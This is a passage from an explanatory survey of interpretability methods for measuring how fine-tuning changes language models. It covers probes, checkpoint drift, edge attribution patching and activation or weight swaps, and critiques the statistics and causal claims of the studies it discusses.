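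Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad found the same weakness in a larger set of exam questions. For OLMo, the knowledge questions averaged 179 tokens and the reasoning questions 135. Across five instruction-tuned models, probes on the activations scored 0.773 to 0.825, while a matched classifier using only the prompts' text scored 0.755. None of the differences was statistically significant. Their tests could have missed a moderate effect, but a high probe score was not enough to establish a distinction between knowledge and reasoning.

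If a direction meant to capture reasoning actually tracks prompt length, its behavior across checkpoints can be mistaken for a result about reasoning. The direction may look stable because each prompt's length stays the same throughout training. If training changes how the model represents long prompts, the direction will turn even though the model's reasoning hasn't changed. Running the text and length classifiers once, before comparing any checkpoints, would expose the problem.

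### Does the direction of drift predict capability?

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) makes the much stronger claim that a model's capability follows the direction of its internal drift more closely than the size of that drift. The main evidence comes from a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, trained on mathematics, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Training can make the router rely on too few sub-networks, and Verma compared two remedies: freezing the router after a warm-up period and adding noise to its choices.

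Both prevented the failure. At the same training step, validation accuracy was 0.555 with the frozen router and 0.650 with the noisy router. Verma reports that activations in the frozen-router run had retracted towards the base model's or beyond, while those in the noisy-router run had drifted outwards. "Direction" here means the sign of one number, positive for outward movement and negative for retraction, not a direction in the full activation space.

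The checkpoints of the noisy run complicate this account:

| Training step | Signed drift from the base model |
|---|---|
| 50 | +0.026 |
| 75 | +0.029 |
| 100 | +0.059 |
| 125 | −0.086 |

By step 125 the sign was negative, as in the weaker run, but validation accuracy stayed high. Verma interprets the reversal as the model settling into a new and better state. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because outward drift counts as improvement and so does inward drift if accuracy is still good. A later chapter also describes the successful path as inward first and then outward, the opposite of the order in this table.

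The comparison with size is weaker still. Verma's summary mostly uses words such as "nonzero" to describe how far the two runs moved, so a reader cannot check how well size would have predicted accuracy. In another case from the same summary, full fine-tuning changed a model's weights more than an adapter did and caused a larger loss of ability, which size could explain equally well.

Verma acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and that nobody has reversed the drift while holding everything else fixed. Two runs with different router treatments are too few to support a general rule. The table is more useful as an example of a reversal, since stopping at step 100 would have given the opposite sign from stopping at step 125.

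### Checkpoints are not independent samples

Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before it, so neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, and statistical tests that treat them as independent samples overstate the evidence. For example, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probe accuracy rose at every one of seven checkpoints from the original training of Pythia-1.4B, and reported a p-value of 0.0004. They used a permutation test, which assumes that all 5,040 orders of the seven values were equally likely and counts the two that are as extreme as the one observed, steadily up and steadily down.

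The reported p-value is calculated as if every order of the values were equally likely, which is not true of a quantity that drifts. If each of the six steps were equally likely to go up or down, all six would go the same way about 3% of the time (1 in 32), which is nearly 80 times the reported p-value. Accuracy probably rose in this run, but the tiny p-value does not show that it would rise in another.

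Resampling checkpoints from a single training run does not show how much a measurement would vary between runs. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) subtracts each test item's activation at an earlier checkpoint from its activation at a later one, then compares these change vectors between items. For each model, it draws 12 checkpoints at random and repeats this 1,000 times. Every draw comes from the same run, so the spread of the 1,000 results shows only how much the measurement depends on which checkpoints are picked.

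The error bars in the study of OLMo and Apertus have the same limit, because they reflect the choice of exam questions within each run. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad therefore describe the two trajectories and do not test them for significance. To support a general claim, researchers need to repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds and treat each run as one observation, however many checkpoints it has. They then need to reduce each run to one number, such as its path length or final projection, and compare these numbers with those from control runs saved at the same steps.

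## Do the largest changes cause the change in behaviour?

A change inside a network can accompany a new behaviour without causing it. Suppose fine-tuning moves every point of the four-point layer by (3, 10), and the network now labels all four texts positive. About 92% of the squared length of the movement lies along the second coordinate, topic, but the next layer uses only the first. Restoring the topic coordinate to its original values undoes most of the movement but leaves C and D mislabelled. Restoring the first coordinate corrects them.

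The same doubt applies to any correlation between an internal measurement and behaviour, such as the one between separation ratios and refusal. Researchers can test for a cause by intervening in the network:

- **Swapping activations.** They run both models on the same input and copy some activations from one into the other. If base activations remove the new behaviour from the fine-tuned model, the behaviour depended on the change at that point. If fine-tuned activations produce the behaviour in the base model, the change is sufficient for it.
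- **Removing a direction.** They cancel the movement along one vector and keep the rest, as in the experiments that removed the mean shift.
- **Freezing components.** They hold chosen weights fixed during training and check what the model still learns or forgets.

Because changes persist in the residual stream, an effect found by copying a whole layer's activations may come from weights that fine-tuning changed in a much earlier layer.

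### Edge attribution patching

Testing every connection in a network by swapping activations takes a separate run for each one. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. An edge is a connection through which a later component *v*, such as an attention head or an MLP, receives the output of an earlier component *u*. The method examines one model at a time:

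1. For each input *x*, write a corrupted version *x′* that lacks the information the task needs.
2. Run the model on both versions and record how much *u* contributes to the input of *v* in each.
3. Choose a metric, such as the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong answer, and compute its gradient with respect to the input of *v* on the original text.
4. Take the dot product of the gradient and the difference in contributions, average it over the inputs and drop the sign.

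importance of edge u → v = | average of gradient · (contribution of u on x − contribution of u on x′) |

If the difference in contributions is (2, 5) and the gradient is (0.5, 0), the score is 1. The larger difference, along the second coordinate, adds nothing to the score because the metric does not depend on that coordinate.

### Comparing change with importance

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether the layers that change most are also the most important for the task (*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*). They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. The tasks were sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets for each.

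They measured change at every layer in three ways. The first was attention divergence. For each token, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. If *p* is a weight in the base model and *q* is the matching weight in the fine-tuned model, the divergence is

KL = sum of p × log(p / q)

Li and colleagues averaged this over tokens, texts and the heads in a layer. For the second measure, they applied the Logit Lens to each layer and scored the decoded answers against the correct ones. The third measure was CKA between the base and fine-tuned models.

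Attention divergence was roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B but no more than about 1 in Llama-2-7B. Fine-tuning improved the decoded answers mostly in the later layers, and CKA fell most in about the last tenth of the network, as in the usual depth profiles.

To measure importance, the team ran edge attribution patching on the fine-tuned models, kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and added up their scores within each layer. Many layers contributed almost nothing. The researchers summarised the concentration with normalised entropy:

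entropy = −(sum over layers of s × log₂ s) / log₂(number of layers)

Here *s* is a layer's share of the total. The result is 1 if all layers have equal shares and 0 if one layer has the entire total. It was 0.40 to 0.74 for importance, consistently lower than for attention change. The layers whose attention changed most were largely not the ones with the most important edges.

Li and colleagues call the relationship between change and importance weak but give no correlation coefficient. Change and importance can peak at different layers and still be moderately correlated, so the finding that their peaks differ is better supported than the claim that the relationship is weak.

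### Validation and freezing

Because the importance scores are estimates, Li and colleagues checked them with real activation patching. They replaced the contributions of the top 400 edges with those from the corrupted input. Across 12 combinations of model and task, performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The drop was larger for the top edges in every combination, by 13 to 38 percentage points. In a separate test, setting all but the top 400 edges to zero preserved at least 90% of performance.

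These checks show that the fine-tuned models rely on the selected edges, but they do not test the layers that changed most. A direct test would copy the base model's activations into those layers of the fine-tuned model and measure how much of the new skill it loses.

The freezing experiment addressed a different question, why fine-tuning on one task harms performance on another. For tasks of different kinds, the harm tended to be greater when their important components overlapped more. Li and colleagues froze the shared components, fine-tuned the remaining weights on the first task and tested the model on the second. In all nine tests, the model scored higher on the second task than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was 84% for Qwen2's translation after training on question answering, but 2% for its sentiment classification after training on translation.

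This suggests that changes to the shared components cause some of the harm. However, freezing any large set of weights limits how far training can move a model, and a model that learns less of the first task may forget less of the second. Freezing an equal number of unshared components, and also reporting the score on the first task, would test both explanations.

Training on one dataset can raise or lower the score on another that shares its components. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two sentiment datasets overlapped by about 40%, and training on one raised the score on the other by 52%. Sentiment and translation overlapped by 34% in one pairing, and sentiment training cut the translation score by 99%.

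### How far the importance scores can be trusted

Edge attribution patching, like the gradient estimate of a change in loss, assumes that effects are linear. Syed and colleagues compared its estimates with the effects of real patching on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were about twice as large as those effects. In the outliers they examined, the effect levelled off as the activation moved further from its original value. The method also fails where the gradient is zero.

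Even so, it was better overall than a slower automated method at recovering sets of components that earlier studies had identified by hand. A ranking can be useful even when the sizes of the scores are wrong. But Li and colleagues add the scores together within layers, so errors in size affect their layer profiles.

The corrupted inputs also differ by task. For sentiment, a language model chose up to three revealing words to mask. For question answering, the researchers masked the answer in the passage, and for translation they masked every English word. An edge could therefore rank highly for translation because it carries information about any English text, even if it has no special role in translating. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of the corruption may differ between tasks, and they rank edges only within each task, but the overlaps they measure between tasks still depend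 on that severity. Using other filler words in place of the mask gave similar rankings in GPT-2 on sentiment, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.72, but this does not test whether masking different words would change the rankings.

The method's most serious limit is that it identifies what the fine-tuned model uses, which may not be what fine-tuning changed. For example, a head that locates the subject of a question may be essential both before and after training. Importance and change could then peak at different layers even if the most changed layers produced the whole improvement. The results are good evidence against choosing a task's most important layers by how much they changed, but they do not show that the largest changes had no effect. Using the difference between the two models' activations in the formula, as in the gradient estimate of a change in loss, would score the changes themselves.

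### Copying activations between models

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) used real interventions to make that comparison between models in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied entity tracking, in which a model reads which object is in each of seven lettered boxes and then names the contents of one box. Llama-7B became better at this task after fine-tuning on arithmetic.

The researchers identified 72 attention heads that account for the skill in Llama-7B. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions by replacing the outputs of all other heads with their averages.

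| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with an adapter | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 1%, so the original mechanism survived fine-tuning. To find where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran Llama-7B and an arithmetic-tuned model on the same prompt, copied the outputs of one group of heads from the tuned model into Llama-7B, and let Llama-7B finish the computation. Patching the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B to the tuned model's performance, and patching the heads that pass on the object's position also helped substantially.

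Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. Their evidence is much stronger than a similarity score, because copying activations into the base model changed what it could do. But a head's output depends on every earlier layer, so the experiment shows where the improvement appears but not which weights produced it. The arithmetic-tuned models also used more heads for the task, about 175, including most of the original ones. The study covers one skill and three fine-tuned models, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern is typical.

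In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied whole layers of activations from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into its base model, one layer at a time, on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This made the base model favour the preferred answers more, mainly when the copied activations came from the middle layers. Chaudhury also used a regression to predict this effect from how far each layer's activations had moved. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, which Chaudhury takes as confirmation of its importance. But the coefficient was negative (−0.18), so the effect was smaller when layer 8's activations had moved further.

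*Representational Inertia* (2026) reports swaps in the other direction. From the middle layers onward, fine-tuned models could still process the base model's activations much as the base model would. In those cases, the later layers' altered weights seem to produce the new behaviour only in combination with the altered activations from earlier layers.

A swap can identify a cause only if the two models behave differently. When Zhao and colleagues exchanged blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-13B, scores on a broad set of exam questions changed by no more than 0.003. Replacing middle layers raised the score slightly and replacing layers at either end lowered it, but differences this small are weak evidence about any layer's role. Swaps can also cause damage themselves. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes an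 odd result in Gemma to this problem: once two models have diverged far enough, replacing activations along almost any direction disrupts the computation. A comparison swap elsewhere in the network is therefore essential.

### Copying weights

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of checkpoints from a model's original training, distinguishes between copying a component's activation and copying its weights into another model. Copying the activation tests whether the component's output is enough to change the behaviour. Copying the weights tests whether what the component learned is enough, because the receiving model must compute a new output from its own activations.

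Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, tried both kinds of swap on base and instruction-tuned Llama models. The models had to obey simple instructions, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas. For each instruction, the researchers found a direction in the tuned model's activations that represents it, and measured the cosine between a model's activation and that direction. They scored each swap by

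share of gap closed = (cosine in patched base − cosine in base) / (cosine in tuned model − cosine in base)

Swapping activations identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while swapping weights identified MLP neurons in the early layers, with little overlap between the two sets. For the capital-letters instruction, disabling a few of the top heads in the tuned model badly damaged its performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues propose that the early neurons create the signal and the middle heads collect it and pass it on. If so, a middle-layer peak in activation patching can come from weight changes much nearer the input.

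The early neurons also worked as a group. Disabling a fairly small set could make performance collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Ranking neurons one at a time may therefore miss some that matter only in combination. Testing every neuron exactly in a model with 13 billion weights also took about 20 days. A gradient estimate took 28 seconds, but only 49% of its top 1,000 neurons were also in the exact test's top 1,000.

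### Standards for explaining a behavioural shift

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* proposes ten requirements for an explanation of how training changed a model's behaviour, partly because new AI laws require developers to document substantial modifications. Its main example is Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

| Requirement | Evidence in the medical example |
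|---|---|
| Measure both models in the same way | identical prompts |
| Locate the change | CKA lowest at the third-to-last layer |
| Connect it to the behaviour | fewer recommendations of urgent care |
| Check that it is robust | similar profiles across seeds and paraphrases |
| Show that it is specific to this training | comparison with a model trained on correct advice |
| Test it causally | activation swaps in both directions |
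| Identify a way to act on it | steering at the same layer made advice safer |
| Find when it began | not tested |
| Keep it traceable | published code and records |
| State claims clearly and with the right confidence | correlational and causal findings labelled separately |

CKA alone meets only the first few requirements, because the difference it located could have been a side effect of any medical fine-tuning. The further tests used 93 prompts describing emergencies:

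| Model | Answers recommending urgent care |
|---|---|
| Base | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuned on correct advice | 36.6% |
| Bad-advice model with base activations at the third-to-last layer | 22.6% |
| Bad-advice model with base activations at the third layer | 7.5% |
| Base model with bad-advice activations at the third-to-last layer | 10.8% |

Copying the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model at the third-to-last layer restored about 65% of the lost recommendations, and copying in the reverse direction reproduced the whole drop. Copying the base activations into the model trained on correct advice did not raise its recommendation rate. These results are good evidence that the harmful change passes through the activations at that layer.

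The swaps do not show that the change in behaviour arises at the third-to-last layer. The base model has done nearly all of its computation by then, so copying its activations should restore much of its behaviour even if the change did not arise in that layer. The third layer is a weak comparison because 21 fine-tuned layers come after it. Swaps at layers next to the third-to-last would be a stricter test.

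The problem was clearer in three larger models, where CKA was lowest at the last layer. Copying the last layer's activations reproduces the base model's output, as the paper acknowledges, so the researchers standardised every coordinate before computing CKA. In Llama-3.1-8B, this moved the lowest score to layer 13 of 32. In Qwen3-4B, the lowest score was then at a layer where swapping produced some garbled answers, so they used the layer with the next-lowest score. In Qwen2.5-14B, the lowest score was still at the last layer, and they used the third-to-last. The layer they used therefore depended on how they scaled the activations and, in two of the three models, on a further choice they made.

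A control model can also rule out a plausible explanation. In another test, the researchers added to each emergency prompt a remark that the problem was probably serious. The original Llama-3.1-8B then recommended urgent care significantly more often. The version trained on bad medical advice hardly responded, and a control version fine-tuned on creative writing showed no significant response either. The lost sensitivity therefore could not be attributed to the medical training, even though comparing only the first two models would suggest that the bad advice had taught the model to disregard warnings.
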